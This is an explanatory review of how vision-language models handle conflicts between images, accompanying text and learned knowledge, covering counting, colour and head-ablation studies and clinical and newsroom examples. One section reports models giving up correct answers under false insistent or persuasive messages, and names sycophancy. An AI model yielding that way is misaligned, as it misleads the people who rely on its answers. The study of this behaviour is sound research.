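# Robustness to knowledge conflicts and hallucination in vision-language models for high-stakes use

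## Knowledge conflicts and what a model should do about them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph or draft a report on a chest X-ray. Its output depends partly on the input and partly on what it learned in training. These two sources usually agree, and which one the model relies on matters only when they disagree or when neither contains the answer.

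### From pixels to words

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. A typical encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then update each vector with information from the others. The resulting vectors are visual tokens, the counterpart of the words and word pieces that a language model divides text into.

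In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. A linear projection converts each token's vector to the width the language model uses for text.

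*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the image tokens come before the text tokens in a single sequence, all of which the language model processes. The model writes one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token, p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where v stands for the image tokens and t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ for the text so far. Nothing in this expression requires the image tokens to have much effect, so if the words of the question already make one answer very probable, the image may hardly change that probability.

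Training encourages this. The language model has usually learned from an enormous body of text before it is connected to an image encoder, and in that text strawberries are red and birds have two legs. The image-caption pairs used afterwards mostly confirm this, because most photographs of strawberries show red ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, illustrate the consequence with a question about a peacock's legs. A model can answer by recognising the peacock and recalling how many legs peacocks have, or by counting the legs in the picture. Both methods give two for an ordinary peacock, so ordinary pictures cannot reveal which one a model used. For a picture of a three-legged peacock the methods give different answers, and models often answer "2". Wang and colleagues call the learned regularity a training prior,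 the answer it favours the prior answer, and the answer the image supports the grounded answer.

These expectations let a model recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a wall, so they should not be treated as a defect to remove. *NoLan* (2026), a study of invented objects in model output, notes that language priors generally help, but finds that a full model can report objects that are not in an image even when its vision encoder accurately detects the ones that are. *NoLan* also compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image. The two were closer on questions where the model hallucinated, which suggests that the image was contributing little to those answers.

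### The kinds of conflict

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. Researchers have studied for some years what text-only models do when this knowledge disagrees with the input, and the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) sorts conflicts into three types. In a context-memory conflict, a prompt or a retrieved document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the input contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict lies wholly inside the model, often because its training data contradicted itself, so inspecting the input would not reveal it. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to models that take images.

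For a VLM, it is more useful to identify which sources disagree. From here on, "knowledge conflict" means a disagreement between two sources an answer could be based on: the image, the accompanying text, another image or the model's parametric knowledge.

The standard example of an image that contradicts a model's memory is a blue strawberry. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made one in *Pixels Versus Priors* by changing the hue of a photograph while keeping its texture and shading, and did the same to many other everyday objects. An image made or edited to contradict what is usually true is called a counterfactual image. An image can also contradict text. Jia and colleagues pair a photograph of the Empire State Building with a description that names it as the Eiffel Tower. In a hospital, a referral note about a left wrist might be attached to an X-ray of a right one. Two images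 can also contradict each other, as when two chest X-rays carry the same patient's name and the same hour, but only one shows a pacemaker.

A missing-evidence question belongs with these cases even though no two sources need disagree. It asks about something the image does not show, so that the right response is to say so. "What colour is the dog's collar?" is such a question when the dog has no collar. (This classification adapts the one in Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *KOALA*, a study better known by its later title, SegSub.)

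### Conflict in the input, hallucination in the output

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Researchers have used the word inconsistently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions would call it correct.

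One proposal is that every test should specify three things: a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task; a view, which is the part of that world the model receives; and a conflict policy, which is the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Together these determine whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

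The definition used here is slightly stricter. If a model describes the patient on a chest film as a retired teacher, the claim may well be true, and the scheme of Liu and colleagues would label it "unknown" if the reference world contained only the film. Here it counts as a hallucination, because the film does not support it and a reader would assume the model had inferred it from the film. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts both clinical content that the image contradicts and content that it supports too weakly. Its definition excludes findings that the model failed to mention. Failing to report a finding that is present is called omission, and it needs a separate term because a report can contain no false statements and still miss a tumour. Fabrication means reporting a finding that is absent.

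Some of the literature doesn't distinguish conflict from hallucination. According to Liu and colleagues, HallusionBench, a test from 2024, recast hallucination as a knowledge conflict between a model's memory and its visual input. It is better to keep the two separate, as *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) does for text models. A conflict is a condition of the input, while a hallucination is a fault in the output. Conflicts "can lead to hallucinations", as Ortu, Jin and colleagues write in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, but they don't always. A model that answers "blue" when shown the blue strawberry has met a conflict without hallucinating. Hallucinations can also occur without a conflict, as when a model misreads the number 41 on an ordinary bus as 47.

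Separating conflicts from hallucination is useful because a hospital can count how many of its films arrive with a note that contradicts them before it buys a model, whereas it can measure the rate of hallucination only by running one. However, what counts as a conflict between image and memory depends on what a given model has learned. Jia and colleagues therefore first ask a model each question without any conflicting material, to establish its own answer, and then add evidence against that answer.

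### Why no source should always win

The obvious fix for a VLM, always giving the image precedence over memory, fails on quite simple questions. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked models two questions about the same picture of a blue strawberry. "What color is this strawberry?" should get the answer "blue". "What color is a strawberry usually?" should get "red", but the models frequently answered "blue" to that as well. The peacock error is the opposite, an answer from memory where the picture should have decided. Making a model favor the image in every case would help with the peacock but worsen its answers about strawberries in general.

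The clearest evidence of this trade-off comes from text-only models. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the underlying facts constant and varied the task. Some tasks told the model to answer only from a passage, some to ignore the passage and answer from memory, and some to report both views and explain the contradiction. On the memory-only task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its prior answer, 33.7 per cent when the passage plausibly contradicted that answer, and 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was far-fetched. On the passage-only task, memory interfered instead, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when a far-fetched passage contradicted what it remembered. Prompts that repeated the passage or asked for a rationale made models rely more on the passage, which improved results on tasks that required the passage and worsened them on tasks that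 required memory. These figures don't measure the size of the effect with images, but a fixed order of priority between sources has the same problem there.

So the question has to settle which source prevails.

| Question | What the answer should rest on | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "What does this image show?" | The image | Report what is visible, however unusual: this strawberry is blue |
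| "What is usual?" | Parametric knowledge | Give the general fact and leave the odd specimen aside: strawberries are red |
| "Is this image genuine, and where does it come from?" | Evidence from outside the image, such as the original file, the photographer or other pictures of the place | Describe what is visible and name the check that is still outstanding |
| A question about an object that the image does not show | Nothing in the input can answer it | Abstain: say that the object is not visible |
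| A question on which the sources disagree and nothing ranks them | No single source | Abstain: set out both versions and say that they contradict each other |

Abstention here means declining to answer, or saying that the evidence is missing or contradictory. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues call such responses deflections in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, and complain that existing benchmarks overlook them. Abstention need not be a bare refusal. In the tasks where Sun and colleagues wanted both views, a model earned credit for presenting each answer and explaining the conflict, which is far more useful to a reader.

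Limiting a product to one kind of question probably avoids the problem for much routine work, but not for unusual cases, where a hospital most needs the tool to be reliable. If a radiology tool only describes films, a policy of always trusting the image over other information may seem to be enough, and it is easy to test. Liu and colleagues' position allows for such a policy, since they don't claim that every task has one correct order of precedence, only that every test assumes some order and should state it.

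### A heart on the right

In most people the heart lies mainly to the left of the midline. Suppose a VLM is asked to describe a frontal chest film that shows the heart on the right. The patient may have dextrocardia, a rare anatomy in which the heart points to the right. Someone may have flipped the image during processing. Or the image may be correctly oriented, but a radiographer put the side marker, the small L or R that identifies the patient's left or right, on the wrong side.

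Suppose the heart appears on the right side of the chest in an X-ray, going by the film's side marker. A model that always follows its parametric knowledge will write that the heart is in its normal position, a hallucination that reads like thousands of correct reports. If the model always follows the image instead, it will diagnose dextrocardia, which the film alone does not establish. A good answer reports where the heart appears on the film as labelled, says that this is unusual, and asks for someone to check the side marker before anyone acts on the finding.

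A better model could sometimes get partway to an answer from the film alone. The air bubble in the stomach normally lies on the left, under the diaphragm. If the heart is on the right and the bubble is still on the left, a flip cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have moved both. If both have changed sides, the film fits a flipped image and a person whose organs are all reversed equally well. A marker that was X-rayed with the patient helps, since its letter appears backwards in a flipped image. A letter that reads normally proves less, because it may be on the wrong side or software may have added it after the flip. The letter is also so small that, on a full chest film shrunk to 896 pixels across, it could fit inside the square represented by one of Gemma 3's visual tokens.

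The example also shows why always favoring the image over parametric knowledge is inadequate, even for pure description. Without the knowledge that hearts normally lie on the left, the model would have no basis for flagging this film as unusual or asking for a check. The model should use parametric knowledge to flag the finding, but not to overwrite it.

### A photograph from after the training data

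News pictures can raise the same problem when the model's knowledge is out of date. Suppose an editor uploads a photograph of a woman taking an oath of office, with a caption that names her as the new prime minister. If the ceremony took place after the model's training data ends, the caption conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge, which still has someone else in office. *Conflicts in Texts* lists updated information as a prevalent cause of conflicts between prompt and memory.

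If the model follows its memory, it may declare a true caption false or name the wrong person. Always following the caption is no safer, because a false caption on an old photograph would also conflict with the model's memory. The image shows only a woman standing at a lectern with her hand raised. Confirming whether she is the prime minister requires checking with the news agency that supplied the picture, looking at the date in the original file, or running an up-to-date search. A good answer describes the scene, says that the caption conflicts with information that may be out of date, and explains how to check who she is.

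### What makes a setting high-stakes

Whether a setting is high-stakes depends on how much harm an error does, how easily someone can notice it, and whether anyone can undo it. A model that gets the colour of a strawberry wrong, for example, harms nobody.

These factors have to be considered together, because a serious mistake that everyone spots at once may do little harm. If a chest film is flipped, a doctor who trusts the labelled side could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. That can't be undone, and the report that led to it would have looked normal. Zou and colleagues stress that unsupported statements from medical VLMs can remain fluent and clinically plausible. Omissions are even harder to notice than fabrications, because a report that misses a nodule, unlike one that invents a nodule, gives the radiologist no place to check. Newsroom errors usually do less harm, but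 a correction does not recall the copies that readers have already shared.

Suppose an uncaught error costs 500 times as much as a human check. Letting the model answer rather than abstain is then worthwhile only if the chance of an uncaught error in that case is below 1 in 500. If reviewers reliably catch nine errors in ten, the model itself can be wrong in up to 1 in 50 such cases. These numbers are invented, and real costs are much harder to estimate, but an error rate that is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs can be far too high for reading chest X-rays.

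## When the picture contradicts what the model knows

In tests, models often make both the peacock error, where they answer from memory despite the picture, and the strawberry error, where they answer from the picture despite memory. How often depends heavily on the pictures and questions the researchers used.

### Counting the fourth stripe

Models' prior knowledge overrides the image most dramatically when they count. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered pictures of things with a well-known number of parts. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to a chicken and a fifth to a puma, removed one piece from a chessboard's starting position, and added or removed a row or column of a Sudoku grid. Their test, VLMBias, has 1,392 images in seven groups: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions, and grids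 of dots or tally marks. The counting questions give no hint of the usual answer. A typical one is "How many legs does this animal have?"

The researchers first showed five commercial models 66 unaltered pictures to check that they knew the normal facts. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five identified every subject and gave every normal count correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent. They gave the usual answer 75.70 per cent of the time and made some other mistake 7.25 per cent of the time. If the models simply couldn't count, their errors would have been spread over many numbers.

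The average combines very different results. Accuracy was 2.12 per cent on the animals and 26.25 per cent on the chess positions. The optical illusions raise the average, with a score of 50.87 per cent. Their questions are yes/no and half of the illusions are unaltered, so a model that always gives the textbook answer gets about half right. The mean of the other six groups is about 11.4 per cent.

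The researchers invented the grids, so the grids don't test knowledge of the world. Each grid follows a regular pattern except in one cell, and the question is about that cell. Models gave the number that fit the pattern in 43.45 per cent of cases and the right number in 22.44 per cent. Models can therefore form expectations from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

Some of the changes are hard to see. Models did better on shoe logos (17.57 per cent) than on car logos (0.44 per cent), possibly because the badge on a car takes up less of the photograph. Poor visibility doesn't explain the models' errors on animals, though. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, and it recovered the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the number of legs, although a classifier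 trained only to find it may do so more easily than a language model does. People given limited viewing time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark, and could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

### Smaller counts and newer models

A starting chessboard has 32 pieces, so a wrong answer there might be an ordinary miscount. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most counts small and pairs each altered picture with an ordinary one that has the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Its 554 pairs include a rabbit with four ears and a giraffe with five heads. In the main version of the test, the model picks one of four numbers.

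Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, but those figures are majority votes of 25 people per image, which hide individual mistakes. Without answer options, models still got 46.8 per cent of the altered pictures right, so the multiple-choice format is not the main reason they did so much better here than on VLMBias. The smaller counts, the different subjects and the newer models could all have contributed.

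When the researchers had removed a part, models gave the usual count 64 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when they had added one. On this test, then, models were much more likely to fabricate an expected part (reporting four legs on a three-legged dog) than to omit an unexpected one (reporting four legs on a five-legged dog). The VLMBias animal images show that a model can also get almost every count wrong when parts are added.

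*CounterCount* also suggests that newer models still have this problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, announced in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but fell to 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Two models with openly available weights did better on the altered pictures: Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open model. All these scores are with reasoning turned off, so they may understate how well the models do with it on. They also measure only one of the two directions of failure. They show how often a model counts what is in an altered picture, but not whether the picture would distort its general knowledge.

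### Telling the model to look again

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the simplest remedy, but it helps little. Vo and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, and accuracy improved only marginally. Showing the models examples of altered animals with the right counts didn't help either, and some reasoning models' replies questioned whether the examples were correct. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models more explicitly that some images had been digitally altered and that counts might be unrealistic, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent.

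Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. In *CounterCount* it added 3.8 points on average across four open models, with a generous limit of 16,384 tokens. On VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer, then fell. This is only a correlation, since harder pictures may lead to longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 answered 36.1 per cent of the questions without any reasoning. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and zoom raised its score from 23.18 to 25.08 per cent, but the model used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

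Removing the backgrounds had a larger effect. In Vo and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent and cut the usual answer from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent of responses. Other wrong answers rose from about 7 to about 27 per cent, so roughly half of the usual answers that disappeared were replaced by a different wrong answer.

*CounterCount* reports a milder version of this experiment. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which improved accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a more general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. These results suggest that models recognise the parrot from the picture and then recall how many wings parrots have. Words can still strengthen the effect. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to an altered image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6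 points.

The same research offers a partial explanation in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other tokens when it computes the next one. In two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the parts to be counted received 35.2 and 19.6 per cent more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. But artificially increasing attention to those parts improved accuracy by only 3.3 points across 14 models, even after the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Misdirected attention is therefore probably a modest part of the problem.

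### The usual colour of a strawberry

The opposite error occurs when a question calls for general knowledge and the picture interferes. Lietzow and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Visual-Counterfact, the dataset that contains the blue strawberry. It has 469 everyday objects, each in its normal colour and in a wrong one. The researchers left out the radish and the spider because their normal and altered colours overlapped.

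Every model correctly named the colour of the object in the picture at least 86 per cent of the time, even on the recoloured images. But the models did well on questions about what colour such an object usually is only when the picture showed it in that colour.

| Model | Usual colour, normal picture (% correct) | Usual colour, recoloured picture (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1 | 17.7 |
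| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7 | 21.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 |

So the models usually knew that strawberries are red, and the picture stopped them from answering accordingly.

Ortu and colleagues found that models also tended to follow the picture when the scenes were stranger. Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, builds on 500 implausible scenes from an earlier collection, WHOOPS!. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent, and Google's Gemma 3 gave it practically 100. With the picture, those probabilities fell to 17 and 0.02 per cent. Over the whole dataset, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the continuation from memory in only 27 per cent of cases, and Gemma 3 in 24 per cent.

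The researchers call this share "factual accuracy", which is a little misleading. The sentence about the wolf doesn't specify whether to describe the scene or state what wolves generally do, and "sun" is a good description of the scene. The 27 per cent is a measure of which source prevailed, not an error rate.

### Why the tests disagree

The wording of the questions accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the counting studies, where models seem to ignore the picture, and the colour studies, where they seem to ignore everything else. VLMBias and *CounterCount* ask about the picture and penalise a model for answering with what is usual. The low scores that Lietzow and colleagues report come from a question about what is usual, which penalises answers based on the picture. Their other question, about the object in the picture, is the fair comparison with the counting tests, and the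 models did well on it.

That still leaves a gap between 86 per cent or more on colour and 2 per cent on extra legs. A recoloured strawberry is blue all over, so almost any visual token that covers it carries the answer. A fifth leg may occupy only a few tokens, and the model has to find and count every leg. How strongly the model expects the usual answer probably matters too. People photograph green strawberries as well as red ones, whereas nearly every dog in a model's training data has four legs.

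Strength of expectation can't fully explain these results, though. Gemma 3 had a stronger expectation of "moon" than LLaVA-NeXT, yet it shifted away from that word more completely. This comparison rests on a single example, the wolf, and the two models differ in many other respects. The studies don't vary the size of the change, the type of property and the strength of the expectation one at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

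Scores can easily mislead when comparing models of different sizes. Vo and colleagues report that larger models in the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families tended to do worse at counting altered objects, and gave the usual number about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. In the colour test, the larger Qwen2.5-VL did far better than the smaller one at naming the usual colour. Both results would follow if the larger model relied more on its memory, which would lower its score on the counting test and raise it on the colour test. But in most of the open families in *CounterCount*, larger models gave the usual count less often, so the pattern isn't general.

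A single score for "robustness to conflict" would therefore mean very little. If one test asks for the count in an altered picture and another asks for an object's usual colour, a model that always followed the picture and a model that always followed its memory would each get one test right and the other wrong, averaging 50 per cent. Even among tests that ask only about the picture, the share of usual answers on altered images ranges from about 20 per cent in SegSub to 39.1 per cent in *CounterCount* and 75.70 per cent in VLMBias. These figures can't be used to predict how often a model will overlook a heart on the wrong side of a chest film.

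### Swapping parts between two runs

Ortu and colleagues point out that most earlier work on these conflicts, including the ConflictVis benchmark, examined only what models output. Other researchers study the model's internals to find what makes it answer from the picture or from what it already knows.

A language model processes its tokens in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens, including the image tokens. It also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. The word with the highest logit is the most likely answer.

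Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another. For the blue strawberry it goes like this:

1. Ask what colour this strawberry is. The model answers "blue". Save what every component produced at the final token.
2. Ask about the same picture what colour a strawberry usually is. The model answers "red". Save everything again.
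3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one attention head with the output that the same head produced in the first run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "red" towards "blue".

They then made the swap in the other direction and repeated the procedure for the other heads and pictures. Each comparison uses the same picture, so any difference between the runs comes from the question.

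To measure the movement they took the logit of the original colour minus the logit of the altered colour, written Δ. For the strawberry, a positive Δ means that red leads and a negative one that blue leads. The restoration score is

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

where the source run supplies the copied output, the target run receives it, and Δ_patched is the difference after the swap. Suppose red leads by 4 in the "usually" run, so that Δ_target is 4, and blue leads by 6 in the other run, so that Δ_source is −6. If copying one head brings the difference to −1, then R = (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5. That head alone has moved the model half of the way from one run to the other, and since Δ is now negative, the answer has flipped to "blue". (The numbers are invented.) A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and a negative score means that it pushed the answer the wrong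 way.

The researchers also swapped the entire residual stream, layer by layer, and found that the decision forms in the second half of the network. The answer from the picture forms earlier than the answer from the model's own knowledge. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, copying the state from the "this strawberry" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers by layer 18, while the reverse swap didn't flip half until layer 21. The gap was much wider in LLaVA-NeXT, where the two swaps reached that point at layers 12 and 31.

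### Removing the heads that bring in knowledge

Most heads had restoration scores close to zero. Lietzow and colleagues selected those more than two standard deviations from the average, which made up 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads, depending on the model. This often-quoted figure includes both "promoting" heads, which pull the answer towards the run they came from, and "suppressing" heads, which push it away. The promoting heads, which bring in stored knowledge, make up only 1.6 to 3.8 per cent of all heads (24 of 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT, for example).

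A cut-off at two standard deviations would select about 5 per cent of the heads even if their scores followed a normal distribution, so the small percentage is not in itself evidence that a few heads are responsible for the effect. That evidence comes from the next experiment, an ablation in which the researchers set the output of all the promoting heads to zero at the final token and asked the questions again.

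Without those heads, between 68 and 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour flipped to the colour in the picture, while only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture changed. Removing the suppressing heads flipped at most 19.2 per cent of the answers about the usual colour. The researchers conclude that a model follows the picture by default and needs a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge.

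The effect of those heads is more concentrated in some models than in others. In the smaller PaliGemma, removing a single head flipped 58.7 per cent of the answers about the usual colour. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4 per cent, because the effect is spread over 21 heads. Some late heads write the name of a colour almost directly into the output, while earlier ones change what information reaches the later layers. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shift attention from the image to the text when the question includes the word "usually". In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but pass on different information from it.

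This is careful work, but the main analysis uses only pictures on which the model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467, depending on the model. It therefore explains how a model manages to say "red" when shown a blue strawberry. It leaves out the failures, where the model says "blue" to both questions. The knowledge heads may be too weak in those cases, which would fit the theory, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

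The main contrast also depends on how the researchers chose the heads. They looked for heads that behave differently when the question changes, so we would expect these to matter most when the question includes "usually". As a check, they kept the question fixed and switched the picture between its normal and altered colours. Removing the heads they found this way flipped between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the answers about the picture. In three of the five models, it flipped more answers about the picture than about the usual colour.

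Lietzow and colleagues take this result as support for their conclusion, since 40.6 per cent is still well below 68. The result suggests that reading the colour from the picture relies on particular heads too, at least in some models. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and propose an experiment that varies the question and the picture together.

The result extends beyond colour. The researchers repeated the analysis on 42 scenes from WHOOPS!, including a snowplow clearing sand, and found nearly all the same promoting heads. Removing the promoting heads identified in these scenes flipped 38.1 to 59.3 per cent of the knowledge answers and 3.7 to 14.3 per cent of the picture answers. But only 17 to 33 scenes per model were usable, and in LLaVA-NeXT the difference between the two rates could have been due to chance.

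### Turning the heads up and down

Ortu and colleagues looked for the responsible heads differently, using a shortcut known as the logit lens, which translates each head's output directly into word scores as if it were the model's final output. They counted how often each head scored "moon" above "sun", or the equivalent pair for other pictures, and selected the 20 heads that most often favoured the answer from memory and the 20 that most often favoured the answer from the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads directed about 60 per cent of their attention to image tokens, and the memory heads a little under 30 per cent.

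The logit lens is an approximation and shows only a correlation, so the researchers then adjusted the heads. They strengthened the memory heads' attention to the text and weakened the picture heads' attention to the image. This raised the share of continuations from memory from 27 to 74 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT, and to as much as 83 per cent in Gemma 3. The opposite adjustment lowered the share in LLaVA-NeXT to 16 per cent. The same adjustment to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

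On POPE, a standard set of yes/no questions about ordinary images, suppressing the picture heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged, while removing the image reduced it to chance. The heads seem to matter when the picture and the model's memory disagree, and not for processing images in general.

Both teams locate the conflict between the picture and the model's knowledge in a small number of heads late in the network. Ortu and colleagues identify particular heads that carry the picture's answer to the output, whereas Lietzow and colleagues describe that answer as what remains when the heads that bring in knowledge are removed. These accounts are compatible, because the main ablation by Lietzow and colleagues removed the knowledge heads and left any picture heads in place. The adjustments by Ortu and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they changed both groups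 of heads at once and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The teams agree more closely about the MLPs. Ortu and colleagues report that the MLPs in LLaVA-NeXT tended to favour the answer from memory. Lietzow and colleagues think that MLPs amplify stored knowledge after the heads have made the choice, which fits four of their five models. The exception is the smallest Qwen, where removing the promoting MLPs flipped 74.0 per cent of the knowledge answers, nearly as many as removing the heads did.

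### Head studies as safety evidence

Given this research, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model failed to detect something or lacks the relevant fact. The model may represent both the right and wrong answers internally but output the wrong one. A developer who responds to every missed anomaly by improving the vision encoder could therefore spend a lot of money on the wrong component.

The studies offer very little evidence that a particular product is safe. The largest model that either team analyzed has 12 billion parameters, and the analysis requires access to a model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model doesn't have. The important heads differ from model to model, so a new version would need a new analysis. Both teams also studied the moment when a model produces a single word, such as "blue" or "sun". A radiology report has many sentences, and the model's expectations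 could override what the image shows in any of them.

Repairing the model by steering its heads with a fixed setting has the same drawback as any fixed order of priority between the picture and the model's knowledge, because the source to trust depends on the question. Adjusting the setting for each question would require judging which source to trust, and the model already gets that judgement wrong.

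Using the picture heads as a warning signal looks more promising. Ortu and colleagues found that these heads tend to attend to the strange part of an image. On 20 pictures, Gemma 3's picture heads typically gave the odd object more than four times as much attention as the background, while randomly chosen heads gave it slightly less than the background. A tool could in principle highlight that region for a radiologist. To count as safety evidence, a trial would have to use films with known anomalies and report how often the signal appears when the model is about to write "heart in normal position". It would also have to report how often the signal appears on films where nothing is wrong.

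## When the accompanying text contradicts the picture

In practice, a model rarely receives a picture alone. An X-ray comes with a referral note, patient history and often reports on earlier scans, and a news photograph comes with a caption. Many products also search a database or the web and add what they find to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Any of these texts can be wrong, out of date or about a different patient, and usually nothing warns the model.

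The accompanying text usually helps, so leaving it out would be a poor solution. In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 10,000 picture questions that require encyclopaedic knowledge. Retrieved articles improved its accuracy by 16.82 per cent overall, but they also led it to give wrong answers to 10.53 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

### Arguing against a clear picture

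In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how easily false text makes a model abandon a correct answer. Their dataset, ConText-VQA, starts from 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and keeps the 920 that all 11 tested models answered correctly. For each question, they took the incorrect option that the models had found most plausible and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

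In one example, the question is what position the highest bird in a photograph is in. The bird is flying, but four false messages state that it is sitting. One asserts this firmly without giving a reason. Another cites the lack of motion blur as proof that the bird is still. A third appeals to the authority of a data scientist who has analysed the image, and the last describes a calm, restful scene. The researchers tested each kind separately, and the table shows the percentage of answers that were still correct after one message.

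| Model | Average | Insistence | Argument | Emotional appeal | Claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 62.3 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 26.4 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.4 | 81.8 | 42.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 59.3 | 10.5 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| All 11 models | 51.7 | 50.9 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 51.3 |

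The two strongest commercial models resisted elaborate arguments fairly well but often gave in to simple insistence, while the larger open models did the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the arguments, which might have helped it resist them, but GPT-4o, which had not, showed the same pattern. Three further messages did less damage than the first. After all four messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro was down to 79.4 per cent and GPT-4o mini to 12.0 per cent.

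A model's confidence is a weak safeguard here. About 28.7 per cent of the false answers that InternVL3 8B, an open model, had adopted by the fourth round were in the highest confidence band.

These figures probably overstate the danger from ordinary documents. Every question started at 100 per cent, so any instability could only lower the score, and the researchers had switched reasoning off. The false text also came from the user in conversation, and models are known to tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. A patient's history doesn't put the same conversational pressure on the model.

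### When models follow the picture instead

*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that whether VLMs follow text more than images depends on the task, though researchers often report that they do. Its dataset has 1,729 mismatched image-text pairs on five subjects: whether two points in a network are connected, whether a function is convex, the roots of polynomials, school science, and where objects are in a photograph. The paper measures bias as the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text, counting only questions the model got right when the two agreed.

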